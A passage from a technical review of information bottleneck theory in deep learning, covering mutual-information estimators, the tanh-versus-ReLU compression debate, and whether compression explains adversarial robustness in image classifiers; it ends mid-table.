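The estimate also depends on the number of units in a layer. A narrow layer has fewer bins, which limits how high its estimate can go. Geiger suggests this could be why the estimates fall from layer to layer in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, whose hidden layers narrow from 10 units to 3. He cites an experiment by Schiemer and Ye in which a layer of 2 units had a lower estimate than the 12-unit layer after it, which is impossible for the true values. Wide layers have the opposite problem, with so many bins that almost every input gets its own. In a convolutional network, Goldfeld and colleagues got roughly log₂ N for every layer,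 even with only two intervals per unit.

Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, argue that the binned estimate is still useful as a measure of geometric size. They trained networks with a two-unit layer on MNIST so that they could plot that layer's activations directly. They compared fixed bins, 0.5 wide, with adaptive bins, each a tenth of the unit's current range. Fixed bins respond to the overall spread of the activations, whereas adaptive bins are unaffected by that spread and respond to clustering within it.

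Basirat and colleagues trained one network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and another without it. With weight decay, the activations of the network's two-unit layer shrank during training from an area of about 47 × 69 to about 7 × 7, and the fixed-bin estimate fell. Without it, the activations spread from about 45 × 36 to 88 × 116, and the compression disappeared. Yet the two networks had almost the same accuracy, 96.6% and 96.4%. When the researchers made the penalty much too strong, all the activations fell into one bin, so the estimate was 0 bits. This looks like perfect compression, but accuracy was only about 11%.

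### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation uses noise in place of bins. The researcher adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the activations, but only in the calculation, so the network itself still runs without noise. Each input now corresponds to a cloud of possible activations. Where clouds overlap, one can't tell for certain which input produced a given value, so the mutual information is finite. A standard formula gives an upper bound on it:

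Î(X;T) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp( −‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ² ) ]

Here tᵢ is the list of activations for input i. The exponential is 1 when two inputs have identical activations and almost 0 when their activations are many σ apart, so the inner sum roughly counts the inputs whose activations are close to those of input i. The estimate is log₂ N when the activations of all N inputs are far apart, because each count is then 1, and it is 0 when they all coincide. Five inputs whose activations form two tight groups of three and two again give 0.97 bits. Changing 2σ² to 8σ² turns the formula into a lower bound.

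Choosing σ has the same effect as choosing a bin width, and a poor choice can distort both axes. Geiger cites a network that Fang and colleagues trained on MNIST, with a reported accuracy of 96.93%. Their kernel estimate of I(T;Y) for its last layer was about 1 bit. A network that accurate on ten equally common classes must have at least about 3.0 bits of information about the label, so the estimate was much too low. Geiger suggests that σ may have been too large.

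### Trainable estimators

A third approach is to train a second network to do the estimating. In the method known as MINE, the second network receives an input together with a set of activations and outputs a score f. Training raises its scores for true pairs and lowers them for mismatched pairs, which the researcher makes by shuffling. The estimate rests on the inequality

I(X;T) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − ln(average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs)

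which gives the information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If T has nothing to do with X, the second network can't tell the two kinds of pair apart and the estimate stays near 0. A second network that is too simple or poorly trained will underestimate the information.

The difference-of-entropies estimator fits two models of the activations, one that sees the input and one that doesn't. The first model's prediction loss estimates H(T|X) and the second's estimates H(T). Subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate of I(X;T). Imperfect models overestimate both entropies, so the result can be too high or too low. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues treated it as an upper bound in their split-computing experiments, but it isn't one in general.

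Trainable estimators don't solve the problem that the true value is infinite. MINE gives poor estimates in that case, as Geiger notes, so Elad and colleagues added noise before using it, which again makes the result depend on distances between activations. The studies Geiger reviews also disagree about compression. Jónsson and colleagues found it in deep layers from the start of training. Darlow and Storkey, who trained a model to reconstruct images from the activations, found it at the end of training and mainly in early layers. Elad and colleagues found none unless they used weight decay.

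*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several more estimators, including EDGE, which sorts activations into groups with a hash function. EDGE begins by binning the activations, so Geiger thinks clustering may also explain its results.

### Networks with real noise

In binning and kernel density estimation, the rounding or noise exists only in the measurement. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with the approach of Goldfeld and colleagues, who made the noise part of the network. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, so later layers received the noisy values. I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights.

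Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance. On MNIST, the network averaged 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and 2,200 with 0.5. At low noise levels, the activations also closely resembled those of the noiseless network, so Goldfeld and colleagues consider the noisy network a reasonable substitute for the noiseless one.

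To estimate I(X;T), they ran each input through the network many times and recorded a layer's activations just before the layer's own noise was added. They then centered a Gaussian with the known noise level on each recorded point. The estimate is the entropy of all the Gaussians combined, minus the entropy of each input's combined Gaussians, averaged over inputs.

The estimator's error has a proven upper limit, but the number of samples needed to guarantee a given error grows exponentially with the number of units. In one experiment, guaranteeing an error of 10% would have required 4 billion samples. The experiment used 4 million, after a check showed that more samples did not change the result.

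A single tanh unit illustrates how such a network compresses. Goldfeld and colleagues gave it the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from the other, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. If the noise leaves all four outputs distinguishable, T holds 2 bits about the input. If training pushes the first class's three outputs so close together that the noise hides their differences, T holds 0.81 bits.

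In larger networks too, I(X;T) fell as activations from the same class drew together and rose when they moved apart, sometimes several times in one training run. Goldfeld and colleagues found that deterministic networks also cluster their inputs, and that the binned estimate follows this clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plots therefore showed clustering during training rather than a loss of mutual information. Clustering isn't essential for accuracy, since one of the noisy networks didn't cluster its inputs and still classified as well as any other.

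### Twenty studies compared

Geiger reviewed 20 studies that tracked information planes during training. Six reported compression, five found none, and nine had inconsistent results. Activation functions account for part of the disagreement, since compression was more common with tanh than with ReLU. But the studies also used different estimators, and Geiger argues that planes from different estimators measure different things even when their axes have the same labels, so their results can't directly contradict each other.

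Geiger also found little support for the idea that compression explains why networks do well on new data. The estimates for convolutional layers typically stayed near log₂ N throughout training, so those layers kept nearly all the images distinct. Yet such networks are among the most accurate, as are some networks designed to be fully reversible. Geiger considers the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

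### Exact counts in binary networks

A network whose activations take only a few values has a finite I(X;T) without any noise. If each of a layer's D units is either on or off, T is a pattern of D bits. The input determines the pattern, so I(X;T) equals H(T), which is at most D bits. For a small task such as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's, one could run all 4,096 inputs and count the patterns exactly.

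With photographs, researchers have only a sample, and it has to be large compared with the number of possible patterns to estimate entropy accurately. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with 1,000 random patterns whose true entropy they knew. The estimate was too low once the patterns had more than about seven bits, and it levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even though patterns of 20 fair bits, for example, have a true entropy of 20 bits.

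By one estimate, based on a known result on entropy estimation, about 800 samples are enough for a layer of up to seven units, and 10,000 are enough for a layer of up to ten. Some earlier studies analysed layers far too large for their sample sizes by this standard. One studied layers of 20 binary units, which have about a million possible patterns, using only tens of thousands of MNIST images.

Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 binary networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task. They measured compression as the percentage drop from the highest I(X;T) during training to the average over the last 50 passes through the data. A large majority of the experiments showed compression of at least 25%, equivalent to a drop from 8 bits to 6. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, I(X;T) for the last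 hidden layer ended just above 3.3 bits, or log₂ 10, so the layer probably had about one pattern per digit, which is close to the ideal of bottleneck theory.

Here the estimate is of mutual information itself, so these results give premise 1 its clearest support, but they don't confirm the original account of a late compression phase. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, I(X;T) was highest after the first pass, when nearly random weights still produced nearly random patterns. Their measure counts a drop at any later point.

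Nothnagel and Geiger also compared final I(X;T) with accuracy on new data across networks with different amounts of weight decay. If compression helped, the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, would be negative. It ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Without two layers that were too wide for reliable estimates, 10 of 17 correlations were significantly positive and four were significantly negative. The results were probably mixed because a layer can compress by losing either irrelevant or relevant information. They tested accuracy only on unaltered inputs, so their results don't directly bear on robustness.

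### When clustering and information disagree

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested whether low I(X;T) always means tight clusters, in which case either could be used as a measure of compression. They used about 500 trained models, spanning eight network designs and five image or text datasets. They measured clustering as the spread within classes divided by the squared distance between class centres, so a low value means tight, well-separated clusters.

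Half of their set-ups used Fischer and Alemi's conditional entropy bottleneck at various compression strengths, with the network learning how much noise to add to each code. The other half used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random number close to 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that under mild conditions this noise makes I(X;T) finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, extending an earlier proof for ReLU. They estimated I(X;T) with the difference-of-entropies method.

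They found that models with more information about the input usually had tighter clusters, the opposite of what Goldfeld and colleagues' work would suggest. On training data, the rank correlation between information and the clustering measure was −0.75 for the bottleneck models and −0.46 for the dropout models. The relationship also depended on training, with correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three dropout set-ups.

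A Gaussian code with one dimension shows how this can happen. If the codes within a class have a spread of s and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the code holds ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits about which member of the class produced it:

| Spread of codes within the class | Noise | Total spread | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.5 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.3 bits |

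The first two codes hold the same information, even though one cluster is ten times as wide as the other. The last has the tightest cluster and the most information. When the noise is fixed, as in Goldfeld and colleagues' networks, a network can reduce the information only by bringing the codes closer together. A network that controls its own noise can add more noise instead.

This weakens the conditional entropy bottleneck argument for robustness, because a bottleneck network with adjustable noise may compress without bringing the codes of a class closer together. But the correlations may instead arise because heavily compressed models also tended to classify poorly, and poor classifiers have scattered clusters. Adilova and colleagues suspect that performance on new data affects both measures, and caution that another estimator might give different results.

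### Recovering a layer's input

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a convolutional layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, instead of estimating mutual information. Such a layer processes its input in small patches, so they sampled 48,000 patches per layer, passed them through the layer, and fitted a linear formula to reconstruct them from the output. Recoverability is the share of the variance that the formula reproduces in patches not used to fit it. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

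Spiridonov and colleagues tested nine networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers that combine neighbouring positions. This drop supports premise 1 only if training causes it, so they repeated the measurement with random weights in each layer. Across these nine networks and four more trained on small images, average recoverability was lower with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of 13 cases. The difference was below 0.05 in every network except AlexNet, where it was 0.10. Most of the loss therefore comes from the design of the layers, such as how many outputs they have relative to the variety in their inputs.

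Recoverability differs from mutual information because it depends on the reconstruction formula and gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. In a simplified Gaussian version of four layers, where both can be calculated exactly, the two measures ranked trained and random weights in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons. Because adversarial perturbations are small, a layer might pass them on even if it loses most of the large-scale variation that recoverability measures.

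### What an estimate can support

In an ordinary deterministic network, a falling estimate of I(X;T) is evidence that activations have become more clustered or smaller relative to the chosen bin width or noise level. Adaptive bins can help distinguish clustering from shrinking. Comparisons between networks are sound only if they use the same estimator, the same settings and layers of similar width, and if the estimates aren't saturated near log₂ N. Estimates can support claims about information itself only if the network has its own noise or very few possible activation patterns, and if there are enough samples for the size of the layer.

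Estimates of I(T;Y) are better justified because the true value is finite. When Basirat and colleagues let a network overfit, the estimate on test images peaked at 3.26 bits and fell to 3.14 as test accuracy dropped from 93% to 90%.

Premise 1 can therefore be kept if it is weakened to the claim that training often draws the activations of each class together. This version may suit the argument about robustness better, because clustering, unlike mutual information, involves distance. But the distances are between the activations of ordinary images, and a network can cluster those tightly and still send a slightly perturbed image to the wrong cluster.

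In *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) used binning and kernel density estimation to estimate how much information networks extract from their inputs. Their estimates were lower for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones. They noted that both methods give lower values when activations cluster more tightly, so the difference may reflect tighter clustering.

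## Activation functions and the compression phase

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies an activation function to it. The tanh function squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, which researchers call saturation. ReLU, a common alternative, outputs the sum itself when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has no upper limit. The first reports of a compression phase came from tanh networks, and critics argued that tanh caused the compression. The dispute matters for robustness because saturated units have very small gradients, which can make a network look robust when it isn't.

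### The original experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave their networks an artificial task. Each input describes 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, each either on or off, which gives 4,096 possible patterns. The label depends only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, with tanh everywhere except the last layer, which used a sigmoid, a similar S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

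They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights slightly, then repeats with the next batch. They didn't use weight decay or any other explicit method of simplifying the network. In case a single run was unusual, they trained 50 networks, each from different random starting weights and on a different random 85% of the patterns.

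All 50 networks followed similar paths on the information plane. The layers' I(T;Y) rose during a fitting phase that took the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). I(X;T) then fell during a compression phase that lasted thousands of epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the same two phases on a second task without the symmetry. They believed that compression was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting.

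Their own results also showed that compression can do harm. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase simplified the layers' representations by discarding irrelevant information, but it also significantly reduced their information about the label.

### Noise in gradient descent as the explanation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of SGD. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Early in training, the average gradient was much larger than the variation between batches, so the weights moved steadily in one direction. After about 350 epochs, when the training error was already small, the average became much smaller than the variation, and the weights began to wander almost at random. They called these stages drift and diffusion. Diffusion began at about the same epoch as compression.

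They argued that random wandering spreads the weights as widely as the training error allows, which maximises their entropy. They claimed that this in turn maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's activations are known. Because I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), and H(X) doesn't change during training, I(X;T) would have to fall.

Under the same theory, depth helps because it speeds up compression. If compression happens by diffusion, the time it takes grows exponentially with the amount of compression, so several small steps take less time than one large step. For example, if compressing by Δ nats takes e^Δ units of time, compressing by 6 nats in one layer takes about 403 units, but three layers that each compress by 2 nats take about 22 in total. In the experiments, label information was still low after 10,000 epochs in a network with one hidden layer, while a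 network with six hidden layers reached the full amount at its output in only 400 epochs.

### ReLU networks and training without noise

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed both the generality of the compression phase and this explanation of it. They first ran Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code and got the same two phases. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Since ReLU has no upper limit, they divided the range up to the largest activation at any point in training into 100 bins.

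In every ReLU layer, the estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training, with no compression phase, yet the network classified new inputs well. The same contrast appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, using kernel density estimation. Westphal and colleagues later compared five activation functions and found that the standard estimate showed compression only for tanh.

Saxe and colleagues also studied linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. The mutual information in these networks can be calculated exactly if the inputs are Gaussian and the measurement is assumed to include a certain amount of noise. They found no compression in either a linear network that did well on new data or one that overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed strongly but still overfitted. Compression therefore didn't indicate how well these networks would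 do on new data.

Training on the gradient of the entire training set removes the randomness of SGD, which makes it possible to test whether that noise causes compression. Tanh networks trained this way still compressed. ReLU and linear networks trained with SGD shifted from drift to diffusion without compressing.

They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. The entropy of the weights measures how much the weights would vary between training runs, while H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input to one trained network. Increasing the first doesn't generally increase the second. The shift in gradient noise itself is not in dispute. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes it in networks that solve physical equations, where a third stage follows in which the average gradient again stands out from the noise.

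One of their experiments is more favourable to premise 1. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the correct output and 70 that didn't. The total I(X;T) showed no compression phase, but the information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. It fell while the network was still learning to use the relevant inputs, rather than in a later phase. The argument about robustness needs only this selective loss, since the attacker in the earlier linear example exploited irrelevant pixels. A network can therefore lose the detail such an attacker would use even when its total I(X;T) rises.

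### Compression in a single neuron

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference between tanh and ReLU with a single neuron that multiplies its input X by a weight w and applies the activation function. They used a Gaussian input and 30 bins, but a simpler version works the same way. Let X be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and let the bins be 0.5 wide. The binned estimate of I(X;T) is then:

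| Weight w | tanh(wX) | ReLU(wX) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1.1 | 2 bits | 1.02 bits |
| 5.5 | 1.47 bits | 2.50 bits |

With w = 0.5, the tanh outputs lie between −0.46 and 0.46, so they occupy two bins equally and the estimate is 1 bit. With w = 1.1, they lie between −0.80 and 0.80 and fill four bins almost equally, which gives 2 bits. With w = 5.5, most inputs saturate the neuron. About 45% of the outputs fall in each outer bin and only 5% in each inner bin, so the estimate drops to 1.47 bits. As w increases further, the estimate approaches 1 bit because nearly every output is close to −1 or 1.

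The ReLU outputs spread over more bins as w grows, from one at w = 0.5 to eleven at w = 5.5, so the estimate keeps rising.

The tanh neuron loses no information at any w, because each output corresponds to exactly one input. The ReLU neuron loses some, because it maps every negative input to 0. The binned estimate still shows compression for tanh and none for ReLU.

Increasing w mimics the growth of weights during training. A tanh network usually starts with small weights, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted that the weights in their network grew significantly as it trained. As the weights grow, the activations first spread over more bins and then concentrate in the outer ones, so the estimate rises and then falls. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the units in their tanh network saturated during training.

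Saturation can't be the only cause of compression, because the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues observed also lowers I(X;T). A layer with several units can cluster its inputs in ways a single neuron can't, and it can do so without tanh.

### The exchange on OpenReview

The original paper by Saxe and colleagues went through public review on OpenReview in 2017. As Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) describe in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases.

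Saxe and colleagues responded by trying kernel density estimation and a third method, based on the distances between neighbouring data points, but still found no compression phase in their ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later tested the ReLU example from the exchange with their own estimator, EDGE, and found two phases.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a weakness in how Saxe and colleagues chose their bins. The largest activation in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and between epochs. If it reaches 100 in one layer late in training, and the researcher divides that range into 100 equal bins, a layer whose activations stay below 1 falls entirely into the lowest bin. The estimated mutual information for that layer is then 0 bits, so the estimate cannot show any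 compression there.

Chelombiev and colleagues instead set the bins separately for every layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. With four such bins, the estimate would be 2 bits for the tanh neuron above and about 1.55 bits for the ReLU neuron, whatever the value of w, so growing weights would no longer produce apparent compression. The estimate can still fall in a layer with several units, for example because the units begin to respond alike.

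They trained 50 networks for each activation function on Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task. The ReLU networks varied with their starting weights:

- some compressed first and then fitted the labels;
- some only fitted;
- in some, the hidden layers' estimates of I(X;T) stayed almost constant.

The estimate hardly changed when averaged over all 50. This could explain why one group presented a ReLU network with two phases while another found none.

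Tanh networks compressed most strongly, and networks with ELU, Swish and centred softplus compressed to a lesser degree. These three functions have no upper limit, although they flatten out for negative inputs. Plain softplus compressed by a different amount than centred softplus, even though the two functions differ only by a constant. The next layer can cancel that constant by adjusting its biases, so both networks can compute the same outputs. The difference in compression must have arisen in training, and saturation can't explain it, because both functions flatten in the same way.

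In experiments by Chelombiev and colleagues, weight decay made the ReLU networks compress late in training, much as the tanh networks did. Basirat and colleagues found a similar effect, but the activations in their networks also shrank relative to fixed bins. Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapt to the size of the activations, so shrinking alone can't explain their result.

In these experiments, compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy on new data, but compression in the output layer did. The output-layer result is less surprising because when a two-class network is confident and usually correct, its outputs gather around two values and carry about 1 bit of information.

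### Exact information in quantised networks

These experiments still estimated the information by rounding activations only when measuring it. Lorenzen and colleagues instead built the rounding into the network. During both training and measurement, they rounded every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer. As with binary networks, they could then find I(X;T) exactly by counting. The rounding hardly affected accuracy.

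In 50 tanh networks trained on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task for 8,000 epochs, the last hidden layer compressed, but the earlier layers kept almost all the information about the input throughout. In 50 ReLU networks trained on the same task for the same number of epochs, no hidden layer compressed, and I(X;T) in the last one rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs. The output layer compressed in both groups.

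A tanh layer in a quantised network can actually lose information, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's result wasn't purely an artefact of measurement. But the loss was confined to one hidden layer and depended on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues had claimed. Lorenzen and colleagues had hoped to settle the controversy but acknowledged that they hadn't.

Numerical precision also affects how much information a layer loses. With 8 bits per unit, even a layer of three units has about 16.8 million possible states, far more than the 4,096 inputs, so it can keep every input distinct. With 4 bits per unit, it has only 4,096 states. Networks with 4-bit rounding lost more information and fitted the data less well, while those using ordinary 32-bit numbers lost almost none between layers. Binary networks are the extreme case of low precision, and Nothnagel and Geiger found compression in most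 of theirs.

Lorenzen and colleagues had to use a very narrow ReLU network, with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, to see compression on MNIST. It showed small compression phases after about 1,500 epochs, but its accuracy reached only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept nearly all the information about the input even with 8-bit rounding. Premise 1 is therefore weakest for networks of a practical size, whose vulnerability most needs explaining.

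### Saturation without robustness

The single neuron also shows what saturation does to robustness. Let the neuron classify each input by its sign, so that the decision boundary is at 0, and compare the two larger weights:

| | w = 1.1 | w = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Binned estimate of I(X;T) | 2 bits | 1.47 bits |
| Slope of tanh(wX) at x = 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| Average slope over all inputs | 0.80 | 1.00 |
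| Distance from x = 0.8 to the boundary | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

If compression made networks robust, the neuron with w = 5.5 should be less sensitive to small changes in its input. It appears to be at x = 0.8, where its output barely changes, but near the boundary its slope has risen from 1.1 to 5.5. Its average slope has also risen, so the neuron that appears to carry less information responds more strongly, on average, to changes in its input. This contradicts premise 3, at least when information is measured by binning.

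Robust accuracy doesn't change. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can push any input within 0.2 of the boundary across it, and 20% of inputs are that close for every value of w.

Real compression would not help either. Suppose the neuron rounds its output to 256 values, as in Lorenzen and colleagues' networks. With w = 5.5, every input above about 0.57 then gives the same output, so the neuron has lost information about those inputs. But the boundary is still at 0, and the same 20% of inputs are vulnerable.

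Saturation can make robust accuracy look higher than it is. Saxe and colleagues suggested that training slows during the compression phase because saturated units pass on weaker gradients. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD also use gradients, so saturation can weaken them. A saturated network could therefore show both a low binned estimate of I(X;T) and a high measured robust accuracy without either causing the other.

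Small gradients alone don't stop FGSM or ℓ∞ PGD, because both use only the gradient's sign. At w = 5.5 the slope at x = 0.8 is tiny but positive, so FGSM moves the input by the full ε in the right direction. Saturation masks the gradient from these attacks only if the gradient rounds to zero or points the wrong way.

Gradients vanish when the computer runs out of precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9. Software usually computes the slope from that rounded output, as w(1 − T²), so the result is exactly zero and FGSM has no direction to move in. With w = 200, this happens for every input more than about 0.045 from the boundary. FGSM with ε = 0.2 would then fool the neuron on only about 4.5% of inputs, so the measured robust accuracy would be about 95%, although the true figure is still 80%. Random search would expose the problem because many of these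 inputs have points within ε that lie across the boundary. At x = 0.1, for example, a quarter of them do.

Gradients can also point an attack in the wrong direction without vanishing. Suppose the neuron's score is tanh(wX) − 0.1X, which still has its boundary at 0. With w = 1.1, the slope at X = 0.8 is 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, so an attacker trying to lower the score moves X down, towards the boundary. With w = 5.5, the slope is 0.003 − 0.1, or about −0.097, so FGSM moves X up, away from the boundary. The −0.1X term is too small to affect any decision, but it determines the direction of the attack once the tanh term saturates.

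### Networks trained to saturate

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) proposed saturation as a defence. Nayebi and Ganguli started from Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Biological neurons have switch-like parts that are mostly far below or far above their thresholds, so small changes in the input have little effect. Nayebi and Ganguli imitated this by adding a penalty to the training loss that pushes each unit towards the flat part of its activation function.

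They tested three kinds of network on MNIST using FGSM with ε = 0.25. Two were fully connected, one with sigmoid units and one with ReLU units, and the third was convolutional. Each entry gives accuracy on unaltered digits, followed by accuracy under attack:

| Training | Sigmoid | ReLU | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.41% | 99.35% / 5.62% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 92.27% / 81.71% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 99.32% / 83.83% |
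| Saturating | 97.01% / 94.43% | 95.24% / 94.59% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

The saturating networks did better under attack than the adversarially trained ones, although their own training included no adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported that the saturating networks resisted iterated attacks, and described the networks' internal representations as flat, compressed and sensitive to very few directions in the input. Taken at face value, these results match what the argument about compression and robustness predicts.

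But the penalty directly rewards small gradients. For a sigmoid unit, it equals the slope of the activation function at the unit's current input. A single neuron can reduce the penalty for most inputs by increasing w, without moving the decision boundary. FGSM is also a much weaker test than PGD.

Nayebi and Ganguli gave another reason to think the robustness was real. The clusters of activations for different classes were further apart in the saturating networks, so Nayebi and Ganguli argued that an attacker would need a larger perturbation to move an input from one cluster to another. This doesn't follow, because activations can move further apart while the inputs stay where they are. For the single tanh neuron with inputs −0.1 and 0.1, raising w from 1.1 to 5.5 increases the distance between its outputs from 0.22 to 1.00, but the inputs are still only 0.2 apart.

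According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Brendel and Bethge replied that the attacks had failed because of the computation's numerical limits. Once they stabilised the computation, attacks on the saturating networks succeeded again. These full networks had the same vanishing gradient problem as the neuron with w = 200. Croce and Hein later traced a similar failure to over-confident class scores.

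The training may still have produced some real robustness in another way. Nayebi and Ganguli found that their saturating networks had many weights near zero and a few very large ones, and they showed that such weights can protect even a linear classifier, which has no saturation. For example, a set of 784 weights of 0.05 has the same sum of squares as a set with 16 weights of 0.35 and the rest zero, but an attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift the first weighted sum by 3.92 and the second by only 0.56. This protection comes from ignoring most of the pixels, so it fits the bottleneck argument better than saturation does. Measuring its contribution in a saturating network would require an attack that doesn't depend on gradients, such as Square Attack.

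## Features that predict the label but are easily disturbed

Premise 2 is that adversarial perturbations exploit the information a compressing network discards. It held in the earlier linear example only because the attacker was limited to irrelevant pixels. Real attackers can change every pixel, and some of the patterns they disturb predict the label well, even on new pictures.

### Fragile features

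Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that computes a number from a picture, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of −1 and 1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every picture in the most damaging way within ε:

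average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A fragile feature is useful but fails this second test.

Suppose a classifier has two measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right class 84% of the time. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.2, the first is still right 79% of the time, but the second is right only 2.3% of the time.

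Ordinary training does not account for the attacker. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives the second measurement 40 times the weight of the first. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a Gaussian model of this kind and found that adversarial training weights the measurements as if each were noisier than it is. This reduces the weight of small-scale measurements most.

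### Training on relabelled adversarial images

To find out whether real photographs contain fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which such features were the main guide to the label:

1. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class.
3. They ran PGD for 100 steps, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, to make the network assign the picture to the target class.
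4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled, because the pictures have hardly changed. The researchers made one version with random target classes and another in which the target was always the next class in the list. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animal photographs into nine groups, with an ℓ2 limit of 3. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures was as follows:

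| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the stricter test. It labels every dog "frog" and every frog "horse". A network that learned what dogs look like would label the test dogs as frogs and score close to 0%. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from the perturbations. The patterns that led the first network to classify an image as a frog also occur in real photographs of frogs, and the new network recognised them there.

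As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network. The new network then scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible content. With perturbations made against the ordinary network, the score on the shifted labels was only 16.2%.

Szegedy and colleagues observed that adversarial examples for one network often fool others. Fragile features could also explain this, because networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for ResNet-50.

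These results are a serious problem for premise 2. The perturbations changed patterns that predict the labels of new, unaltered pictures, and a bottleneck is meant to keep such patterns.

### Filtering the training pictures

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is closer to compression. For each training picture, they started from another picture chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of a chosen network. The result kept the features that this network used and lost much of the rest. They then trained new networks on the filtered pictures without any adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, with ℓ2 limits:

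| Training | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
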